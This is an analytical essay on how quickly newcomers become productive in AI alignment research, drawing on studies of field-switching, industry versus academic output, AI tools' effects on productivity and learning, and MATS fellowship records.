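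In the abstract of an early draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year, and described a change of that size as small. The published abstract gives no such figure, so the $1 million is best treated as a rough indication.

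Directed funding can still be worthwhile. Myers found that the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

These costs apply to scientists who have to be persuaded to switch fields. A funder who tried to draw well-established professors into alignment might face similar costs, and would probably do better to start with those whose work is already close to it. Applicants to a safety fellowship may need a salary and a mentor, but nobody has to pay them to become interested. Myers's estimates don't measure how well researchers do after they switch.

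### Three people entering alignment

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people from different backgrounds become productive in alignment, although MATS scores its applicants' experience as direct, adjacent or distant. Evidence from other fields can still suggest what is likely to be difficult for entrants as different as a machine learning engineer, a physicist with ten years of publications and someone who has just finished a bachelor's degree.

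The engineer already knows most of the methods, so she could probably contribute to someone else's alignment experiments soonest, though she would still have to learn what alignment researchers have tried before. A pivot score wouldn't apply to her if she has never written a paper. If her job has been to build what other people specified, she may have had little practice choosing research questions, so a quick first contribution doesn't mean she will soon be ready to become a research lead.

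The physicist has had that practice, but he has to replace more of his technical knowledge. If his first alignment papers cite almost nothing he used to cite, they will be large pivots, which rarely lead to hits. He could reduce the distance by choosing a problem where his mathematics is useful, or by spending some months on machine learning before trying to lead a project. Joining a team of specialists might also help, although Hill and colleagues found a penalty in collaborative work too.

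Moving can still be worthwhile even if it lowers his hit rate. Suppose 6% of his physics papers would be hits, but only 3% of his alignment papers. Moving would still be worthwhile for someone who values an alignment hit more than twice as much as a physics hit. A safety funder also has to compare him with the other people it could support. If the next-best candidate would write just as many papers but only 2% would be hits, the physicist is the better choice, even though he was more successful in his old field.

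If the graduate has a computer science degree, she may hardly be changing field at all. If her degree is in biology or philosophy, the doctoral evidence suggests that she will need more time, but gives no clear reason to expect her to publish less than other beginners. In either case she has to learn how to do research as well as what to research, while the physicist learned how to do research years ago. That would be a small disadvantage with 15 years before the deadline, but with three she would probably spend most of them on questions that a mentor had chosen, so the choice of mentor would matter more for her than for the other two.

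## How research output differs between industry and universities

After training, an alignment researcher might work at a university, a non-profit or an AI company. Most studies of research careers count papers, which is reasonable for academics because publishing is a large part of their job. Company researchers also do a lot of work that never becomes a paper, so counting papers can make them seem much less productive than they are.

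### What changes with the employer

Professors can usually study anything they can get funded. Company researchers have less choice, because their employer wants results that improve its products or, on a safety team, help it train and release models safely. Published papers reflect these priorities. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) found that companies were involved in a relatively large share of papers on computer vision, language and machine learning, but in hardly any on the theoretical and philosophical foundations of AI.

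Companies also have far more computing power. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025, and that the figure could reach $650 billion in 2026. A university group can experiment on models that anyone can download, but it usually can't train a very large model or examine the internals of a company's private models.

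Critics of the doctorate point out that feedback can come sooner at a company. Teams can also be larger, which makes ambitious projects possible but leaves each person with less of the credit. University researchers can normally publish whatever they find, but company researchers often need permission, which they may not get if a result would help a competitor.

These differences mean that a researcher's paper count can fall while their contribution rises. Suppose Nadia publishes three papers a year at a university, each with three co-authors. She then joins an AI company and spends a year building a test for deception, which the company runs on every new model before release. She publishes one paper about the test, with 19 co-authors. Her paper count falls by two-thirds, and with fractional counting her output drops from 0.75 papers to 0.05. But that year may well be the most useful of her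 career if the test leads the company to fix a dangerous model.

### Company papers receive more citations

Färber and Tampakis compared about 72,000 university papers, 1,500 company papers and 3,800 joint papers on AI published since 2012. Company papers averaged 83.6 citations and joint papers 70, compared with about 17 for university papers. Company papers in electrical engineering had no such advantage, so the advantage isn't a general feature of company research.

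A few highly cited papers account for much of the gap. Google's papers received most of the citations to company research. Without them, the company average falls to 41.3 citations, and without the top three companies it falls to 24.3. At five leading AI conferences, the median company paper and the median university paper both had 5 citations, even though the company average was more than three times as high. Someone who joins a company therefore shouldn't expect a typical paper to be cited much more than before.

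Universities seem to contribute more of the unusual ideas. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI conference papers by company, university and mixed teams. Company teams' papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than university teams' papers to be in the most-cited tenth five years later. But university teams' papers drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work, which the study uses as a measure of novelty. In 2020, their median score on one such measure was 2.8 times that of company teams. Mixed teams' papers received many citations but were less novel than university teams' papers.

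Company teams also built most of the leading models. Liang and colleagues examined a list of notable language and vision models and found that company teams produced 25 of those from 2022 and university teams two. The list included only models used in large projects, which favours companies.

Citations may overstate how much company papers contribute. Liang and colleagues found that company teams were especially likely to cite other company teams. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports a similar pattern for papers funded by large technology firms. A paper that introduces a popular model also gets citations from researchers who use the model, whether or not they learned anything from the paper.

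Novelty may matter especially in alignment, because the field is so unsettled that it would be risky for everyone to work on the questions a few companies find most pressing.

### Companies hire people who are already successful

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tracked 60,701 AI researchers through their publications. Those in industry published fewer papers a year than academics but received about twice as many citations per paper. Researchers who had moved from universities into industry had the strongest records.

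This could be a selection effect. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that academics whose papers received more citations were more likely to move to industry. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a much larger estimate, from a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, researchers who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as researchers ten years into their careers with average citations. That comparison combines the effects of youth and success, so success alone would account for only part of the difference.

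Publishing helps researchers get hired. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the probability of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. If the two groups were as similar as they appeared, firms were responding to the publication itself as well as to the researcher's ability.

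### What happens after people move

Jurowetzki and colleagues matched researchers who moved to industry with similar researchers who stayed at universities, to separate the effect of working in industry from the effect of whom companies choose to hire. Those who moved gained a citation advantage at first, but it faded over about ten years.

A later study led by Jurowetzki, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), also found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. The study covers about 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The longer people had spent in industry, the less cited, novel and disruptive their papers were. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it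 built on.

Liang and colleagues, by contrast, found that company teams' papers were on average 42% more disruptive than university teams'. Both results could be right, because Liang and colleagues compared different teams, while the other study followed people over time. If companies hire researchers whose work is unusually disruptive, those researchers' papers could become less disruptive and still be more disruptive than the average university paper.

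Researchers' citations can fall after they join a company even if their work is just as good, because companies decide which results to release and may keep the most valuable ones secret. Citations could also fall if companies tend to hire people during unusually successful periods, since the later papers of such people will often be less successful wherever they work. Comparing them with equally successful researchers who stayed at universities helps to allow for this, because those researchers' successful periods end too.

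Studies based only on publications also lose track of people who stop publishing. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* by linking papers and patents to American employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. They compared people who left universities for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities. Three years later, those who went into industry published 65% fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group, but obtained more than six times as many patents. Patents were rare to begin with, and the chance of obtaining any in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

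Some of the fall in papers came from people who stopped publishing altogether. The probability of publishing anything in a given year fell by about a third, so about two-thirds as many people published. Since total output fell to 35% of what it would have been, those who did publish must have written about half as many papers as expected (0.35 ÷ 0.67).

The two groups had followed similar trends before the moves, so the new jobs probably explain much of the change. But some people may have moved because they had already decided to do a different kind of work. Akcigit and colleagues count anyone who has published mainly on AI as an AI researcher, and nearly any employer other than a university as industry. Their 65% figure therefore includes people who became engineers or managers, and the fall may be much smaller for those who join a company's research team.

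A researcher who published 65% fewer papers would receive 30% fewer citations in total even if each paper were cited twice as often. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year.

Some of these researchers may also really contribute less. Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue in a working paper that dominant firms sometimes hire top researchers mainly to keep them away from rivals. The International Center for Law & Economics, which discusses the paper in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, is sceptical and suggests that economists are too quick to explain puzzling business practices as attempts at monopoly. If Wu and Qian are right, though, part of the missing output was never produced, even privately.

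Researchers who move to companies publish less and patent more, but these studies did not measure the value of their internal work, so it is unclear whether the move makes them more productive. A safety funder can also learn very little from an increase in patents, because a useful safety method may never be patented.

### Moves between universities

An institution's effect on output is easier to study when the job stays much the same. Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, followed 11,535 American professors who changed university between 2011 and 2020. For each professor, they fitted a straight line to the results from before the move, then checked whether later results departed from it.

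A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose a professor publishes 2, 3 and 4 papers in the three years before she moves, and 5, 6 and 7 in the three years after. Her average has doubled from 3 to 6, but she was already adding one paper a year and might have done just as well if she had stayed.

Yan and Ni found that most professors' output changed little after they moved to another university. The number of publications stayed within about 5% of the predicted level, and moving to a more prestigious university brought no lasting gain. Four years after the move, citation impact was about 11% below its earlier trend. The clearest change was a small increase, of about two percentage points, in how much professors worked with new people.

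Expecting a professor's output to keep rising in a straight line may be too demanding, because output often rises quickly early in a career and then levels off. A professor who keeps to her earlier trend after moving may therefore have benefited from the move. To check their results, Yan and Ni matched 6,837 of the professors who moved with colleagues of the same rank in the same departments who stayed. The two groups' output and citations changed by almost the same amount. Something else could still have happened at the time of the move, such as a new grant, but there is little sign that changing university makes established professors much more productive.

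Yan and Ni's study is an imperfect guide to what happens when someone joins an AI company, because it excludes everyone who quit academia. A professor who changes university can usually take her research agenda and collaborators with her, and she can publish as freely as before. At a company she might have to give up her agenda, but she could run experiments that no university can afford.

The professors were also well past their training. Yan and Ni suggest that institutions may matter more when people are still forming their skills and networks, as most new alignment researchers are. Their findings are most useful as a warning about how to judge employers. If a company's new researchers do well, a funder should first ask whether they were already improving at the same rate before they joined.

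### Alignment work that never becomes a paper

Many people who finish AI safety training, including some MATS alumni, go on to work at AI companies. If these companies choose the strongest candidates, publication counts will especially understate the success of programmes whose graduates the companies want to hire.

Suppose a fellowship has ten graduates. Five are strong researchers who would each publish three papers a year at a university, and the other five would publish one each, for an average of two. If the strong researchers all join companies and publish 65% less, the average falls to about one. Measured by paper count, the programme looks half as successful, even though its graduates are just as capable and may be doing more useful work.

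Companies may also have become less willing to publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen noticeably since. The number of such papers may not have fallen, because the conferences grew tenfold over the decade. But Coakley and colleagues suggest that as AI has become more profitable, companies may have grown more reluctant to publish work close to their products.

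Safety research could be an exception, since a company may gain from having its rivals use safer methods too. None of these studies counts alignment papers separately. The closest figure comes from Färber and Tampakis, who found that about 7% of AI ethics keywords came from papers with company involvement, about the same share as in AI as a whole. But AI ethics covers many topics besides alignment, and their data end in 2021.

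Even an accurate count of safety papers would leave out work that companies keep private. A company that publishes 50 safety papers a year might have completed 60 projects or 500. A funder that wants to know what its former trainees have achieved at a company would need to look for results that other people used. One public source is the system card, which a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. A trainee may have designed one of those tests. Others may have changed how the company trains its models, or built a monitoring tool that another team relies on.

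A funder who learns that a trainee's work was used should also ask what the trainee did personally, who chose the question, and what the company would have done without the result. A system card can draw on the work of a very large team, and a test that appears in one may have had no effect on the decision to release the model. Former trainees may exaggerate, and two people on the same team may each claim most of the credit, but a manager could often confirm the main facts without revealing anything confidential.

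Measuring time to productivity in a company also requires different milestones. Someone who has worked there for five years without publishing hasn't reached a first lead-author paper, and a hazard calculation would count them as still waiting for one. The first result that another team uses would work as a milestone in both companies and universities, as would the first project on which the researcher chose the question and directed other people's work. A researcher who reaches the second milestone is close to what AI safety organisations mean by a research lead.

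Unpublished work can be useful sooner than a paper. A company might start using an internal safety test within weeks, which is an advantage if the deadline is close. But other companies can't adopt a test they don't know about, and outside researchers can't check whether it works. If three companies each spend a year secretly developing the same test, they do three years of work when one company could have developed it in a year and published it for the others. A funder should usually value a method less if only one company can use it, unless that company is building the models that most need it.

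## How AI tools change the time newcomers need

Most of the careers in these studies took place before researchers could ask an AI model to write code, run an experiment or explain a paper. People who start training in alignment now can, so the academic figures may be a poor guide to how long they will need to become productive.

AI tools could change how long newcomers take to become productive by speeding up particular tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment. They could also change how much people learn from those tasks, and which human skills are scarce. A newcomer might finish a first project in half the time but still take longer to become a research lead, if they learned little from the project or if it prepared them for work that AI now does.

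### Scientists who used AI became team leaders sooner

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that natural scientists who used AI in their research took an expected 7.33 years to go from junior to established, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't. The study, which *Nature* later accepted, covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, but excludes computer science and mathematics.

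"AI" here covers decades of machine learning as well as chatbots. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957. Many used older statistical methods such as support vector machines, which learn to sort data into categories. A biologist who trained a neural network to count cells in 2016 would be classed as an AI user, but a chemist whose chatbot wrote all her code in 2024 would be included only if her title or abstract made that clear.

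A scientist counts as established after being last author on one paper. This is a lower bar than the third last-author paper that She and colleagues required of physicists, and much lower than being a research lead. It still seems to mark a real change, because in papers that describe who did what, junior scientists took on more of the conceptual work, such as coming up with ideas, until around when they first became last author.

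To estimate the waiting times, Hao and colleagues used a birth–death model, which describes how a population changes as members join and leave. The population here is junior scientists. A "birth" is a new scientist's arrival, and a "death" is the point at which they stop being junior, either by becoming established or by leaving academia. The researchers modelled these two exits separately. If people arrive and exit at random but at steady rates, the share of future leaders who are still junior after t years is

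S(t) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which they become established. The researchers average only over waits of more than a year, which gives an expected wait of

1/λ + 1

λ is about 0.16 for an expected wait of 7.33 years and about 0.13 for one of 8.70 years. A few very long waits raise these averages. In the model, half of the AI users who became established did so within about 5.4 years, and half of the non-users who became established did so within about 6.3.

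The model assumes that a junior scientist in their sixth year is no more likely to become established in the next year than one in their second. It fits the data closely but gives little information about how people learn to lead.

The 1.37-year gap is also weak evidence that AI speeds anyone up. Hao and colleagues left out everyone who was still publishing after 2022, because they could not tell how those careers would end. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so chatbots had almost no effect on the result.

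This rule also truncates the data, which may make AI users look faster than they are. A scientist who started in 1985 could take 25 years to become established and still be in the sample, but one who started in 2012 had only about ten. AI users probably started later on average, because AI use became far more common over the period. If so, the sample leaves out more of the AI users who took a long time to become established.

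AI users may differ in other ways, such as having better-funded laboratories or stronger programming skills. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, AI users still published more and were cited more. But that comparison measured output rather than the time taken to become established, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully show that AI was the cause.

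### How much AI speeds up a task

Experiments can measure the effect on speed more directly. In an early one, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked software developers to build a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, finished 55.8% faster. The results also suggested that such tools could help people move into software careers.

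Later trials with experienced developers were less encouraging. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025 (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

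METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents, which can carry out a whole task by themselves. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

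Becker and colleagues think the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts her total from 80 hours to 44. If she withholds the two long tasks, her measured saving will be zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

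AI models have improved a lot since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

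Doing a task faster is also different from producing more value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa inferred from this only that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. When code takes less effort to write, people write code that would not have been worth the effort before.

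None of these trials followed newcomers to research. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them. For someone entering alignment, being able to do new kinds of work could matter more than speed. A physicist who has never trained a language model might need two months of study before running a first experiment by hand. With an agent, she could run one within a week, though she might not understand the result.

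### How much people learn when AI helps

Shen and Tamkin tested this at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could produce correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

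The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from fixing them alone. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

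How people used the assistant made a large difference:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
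| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These results are weak evidence that newcomers only need to ask for explanations. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better prepared. They also did only about as well as people without AI.

The participants were new to Trio but not to programming. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four for three years or less. An earlier pilot with 20 people suggests how AI might affect people who lack the basics. In the group without AI, several people struggled with ordinary Python and only 60% finished in time, compared with 90% of the AI group. The AI group was clearly faster but did much worse on the quiz. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin added hints about basic Python, and the difference in speed was no longer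 significant.

Someone who scores lower after each task can still learn faster overall if AI lets them finish more tasks. If AI halves the time an experiment takes and the researcher learns 30% less from each one, they learn 40% more per month (0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4). In this study people saved little time, so they also learned less per hour. Today's agents save more time, but they also leave people with less to think about, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to harm learning more than a chat assistant does. A quiz taken minutes after a task also can't show what someone will know after a year of using AI every day.

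Competitive programming provides some evidence over longer periods. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice website that does nothing to stop people using AI, from 2018 to 2025, and checked which of them qualified for two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI alongside their own practice and excluding those who used it instead of practising. The study was observational, so other differences between users could explain the result. But two people with very different levels of skill can produce equally good work with AI, so a fellow's first paper is weaker evidence of ability than it used to be.

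### Which skills AI safety organisations want

At the end of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Technical organisations mostly wanted "Iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. But most interviewees expected "Connectors", who create new research directions, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more day-to-day experiments. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years.

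Interviewees also reported that senior engineers get much more out of AI agents than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly and tell it what to change, whereas junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. This seems to conflict with earlier studies, which usually found that less experienced workers gained most from AI. The results may differ because early tools mainly supplied knowledge that beginners lacked, while agents produce large amounts of work that somebody has to judge.

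These are impressions from a small number of interviews. MATS Research has not checked how well its similar 2024 report predicted what organisations would want. Employers may also be wrong about their future needs. An organisation that says it will want Connectors in two years may still hire mostly Iterators if it has one strong agenda and many experiments to run.

Evidence from Anthropic supports the expectation that AI will do more of the execution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with internal data and about 15 staff interviews. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up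 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by more than that, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress also depends on the computing power used to train models, so to double it through better methods alone, researchers would have to improve their methods two to three times as fast. Those improvements depend in turn on experiments, which need computing power as well as labour. If the two matter equally,

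rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stayed the same, the combined labour of researchers and AI would have to grow four to nine times (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain, of 12 times.

The answer depends heavily on how much computing power Anthropic added for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar model in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. Doubling the rate of improvement then takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers would have bought more computing power for them, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration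 to less than half.

Even the lower estimates imply that AI is doing a substantial amount of research at one leading company. They don't show how much of that research newcomers used to do, or whether alignment research has sped up by a similar amount. METR's estimate concerns tasks with clear answers, and the question of which alignment problem to work on rarely has one.

### Quicker first contributions, or fewer first jobs

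New researchers usually start by running someone else's experiments. AI may let them do this within weeks, or it may do the experiments so well that nobody needs newcomers to run them.

For now, there is still work for newcomers. Organisations wanted Iterators at the end of 2025, and AI models still fall short of a good employee in some research jobs. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, could fully automate AI research and development, though companies could hire fewer beginners without full automation.

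Hao and colleagues' data may contain an early sign of this. Papers that used AI had 31% fewer junior authors than other papers (an average of 1.99 versus 2.89), but only 11% fewer established ones. AI may have replaced some of the juniors' work, though papers that use AI may also involve less of the laboratory work that needs many people.

A newcomer's value also depends on what their mentor could have done without them. Suppose a mentor spends five hours a week supervising a fellow who completes one experiment a week. With AI tools, the fellow completes three. If the mentor could spend the same five hours directing AI agents and get two experiments, the fellow adds one, the same as before. If the agents could complete three, the fellow adds nothing to that week's research, even though they now reach their first lead-author paper much sooner.

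The fellow may still be worth training for what they will do later. MATS Research found that organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others, and AI does not obviously fix that shortage. If organisations respond by giving routine experiments to AI agents and hiring only people who need little supervision, newcomers will have fewer chances to become the research leads those organisations expect to need.

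On the other hand, AI could help people learn to choose questions. If AI cuts the time needed to test an idea from six months to two, then in 18 months a newcomer can see how nine ideas turn out instead of three. They would learn most if they chose the ideas themselves, predicted the results and worked out why when a prediction was wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether people develop good judgement faster this way. Some alignment experiments will also stay slow because they need a lot of computing power.

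AI will therefore probably shorten the time to a first experiment or paper more than the time to becoming a research lead. Those early milestones will also be worth less as AI gets better at the same work. How soon that happens depends on when AI can replace human researchers altogether, but a programme that trains people only to carry out experiments is riskier than it was a few years ago.

Programmes will also find it harder to tell who is ready to lead. Some organisations told MATS Research that three-month projects were already too short to show who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision. With AI, a fellow can produce a good paper while relying on both a mentor and a model. A programme could test whether fellows can check an agent's work by asking them to explain their results and find errors in an experiment without using AI. It could also ask them to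 propose a project and defend it, to see whether they can choose worthwhile work for an agent.

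## What the records of AI safety training programmes show

Some AI safety training programmes have now run long enough to have their own records, which are a more direct guide to such training than academic careers are. MATS has released the most detailed records, covering how soon fellows published, how their mentors rated them and where some of them went to work. They don't show what the same people would have done without MATS.

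### How MATS works

For the summer 2026 cohort, about 2,200 people applied to one or more broad research areas, such as empirical research or policy. The figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of analyses that the organisation seems to have produced for its own use. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard and scored the rest against written criteria. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives the formula for empirical research:

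score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS first multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. A physicist who scored 8 out of 10 for research skills in a distant field would therefore drop to 4.8, and would need about 4.6 more points out of 10 for technical execution to make up the difference.

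About 600 people got far enough to apply to particular mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted. Roughly 120 received offers, and another 63 went on a waiting list.

The main MATS programme runs full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and get past obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

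How much practice fellows get in choosing questions depends on the mentor. One group of mentors for autumn 2026 assigns the direction of the project and leaves fellows to decide how to pursue it. Another mentor lets fellows propose almost anything related to AI and biosecurity. Researchers from Anthropic pitch several projects, and fellows spend about a week trying them out before giving their preferences.

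After the three-month main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS selects among them using their mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of their work in the main programme, and reports that about 75% of fellows continue. Most fellows therefore now spend 9 to 15 months in MATS.

Much of the finished research comes from the extension. Fellows in the April to July 2024 extension told MATS that they had only started to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension is often the only time fellows produce work that outsiders can assess.

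### What early alumni reported

In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four programmes, between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were working on alignment: 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently.

Of the alumni who replied, 68% had published alignment research since starting MATS. The most common kind of publication, at 45%, was a post on the forum LessWrong, which doesn't require peer review. There must have been about 157 alumni in total, so the share among all of them could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those who didn't reply had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

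In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is easy to agree to. Only 24% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month, including 10% who put the gain at more than six months. Some of the others may have thought that they would never have published without MATS, so they could not have given a number of months.

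### How soon fellows publish

The 2026 analyses cover more recent cohorts and don't rely on alumni to report their own publications. They consist of 31 short studies, generated on 10 May 2026 to help MATS design its autumn selection process. They use application records and mentors' ratings that few people outside MATS could have had. One technical note mentions saving a problem to "project memory", which suggests that an AI agent did some of the work. Several of the written summaries don't match the tables beside them, so the tables are more reliable.

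MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts the fellows who had at least one tracked publication. It groups fellows by the last phase they took part in. A number ending in ".1" means an extension, as in "MATS 5.1", MATS's name for the extension of April to July 2024. The 6.0 group therefore includes only people who left after the main programme, but the 9.0 group includes everyone in that cohort because the analysis has no separate group for its extension.

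The last column below combines the two groups to make the cohorts easier to compare. MATS reports the time available to cohorts 6 and 9, and the other times are estimates based on an assumption of two cohorts a year.

| Cohort | Time to publish | Main programme only | Extension | All fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | About 6 months | – | – | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| 8 | About 1 year | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
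| 7 | About 1½ years | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 6 | About 2 years | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 5 | About 2½ years | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |

About one fellow in seven had a publication after six months, and about three in five had one after a year. The share then levelled off at around three-quarters. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* attributes the low figure for cohort 9 mostly to truncation, meaning that its fellows had not had enough time to publish.

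This is only a rough curve of time to first publication, because each row describes different people. Cohort 5 had the longest to publish but did worse than cohorts 6 and 7, so something other than time must matter. Its fellows may have been less experienced or worked on slower projects, or MATS may have missed some of their papers. The table includes only 25 of the 36 people who took part in the cohort 5 extension. Some of the other 11 may have returned for a later cohort and been counted there instead. MATS could draw a much better curve by recording the date of each fellow's first publication and following every cohort from its first day.

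Fellows who stayed for the extension had more time and support, but their mentors had also endorsed them, so the difference between the two middle columns doesn't isolate the effect of the extension. The extension has also become less selective. Among the fellows in the table, 44% of cohort 6 stayed for it, compared with 78% of cohort 8. The 94% in cohort 6 therefore describes a more carefully chosen group than the 63% in cohort 8.

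These data count a publication whatever its value and whether or not the fellow was its lead author. By January 2026, MATS had counted more than 160 papers by more than 500 researchers, or roughly one paper for every three people. Most fellows could still have published, since a shared paper counts for every co-author. Some of the gap between this ratio and the share of fellows who published may also come from differences in which publications MATS counted.

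MATS reports that mentors thought 77% of the cohort 5 fellows they evaluated could get a paper into a top conference within a year. More than two years later, only 65% of the cohort had a tracked publication of any kind. However, the mentors were judging what fellows could do, and some fellows may have taken jobs where they had little reason to publish.

### Predicting who will do well

A funder would get more from each place if MATS could predict which applicants would become good researchers. MATS compared application data with mentors' later ratings of domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. The data explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. The written summary gives the figure as less than 25%, which is true only of cohort 7.

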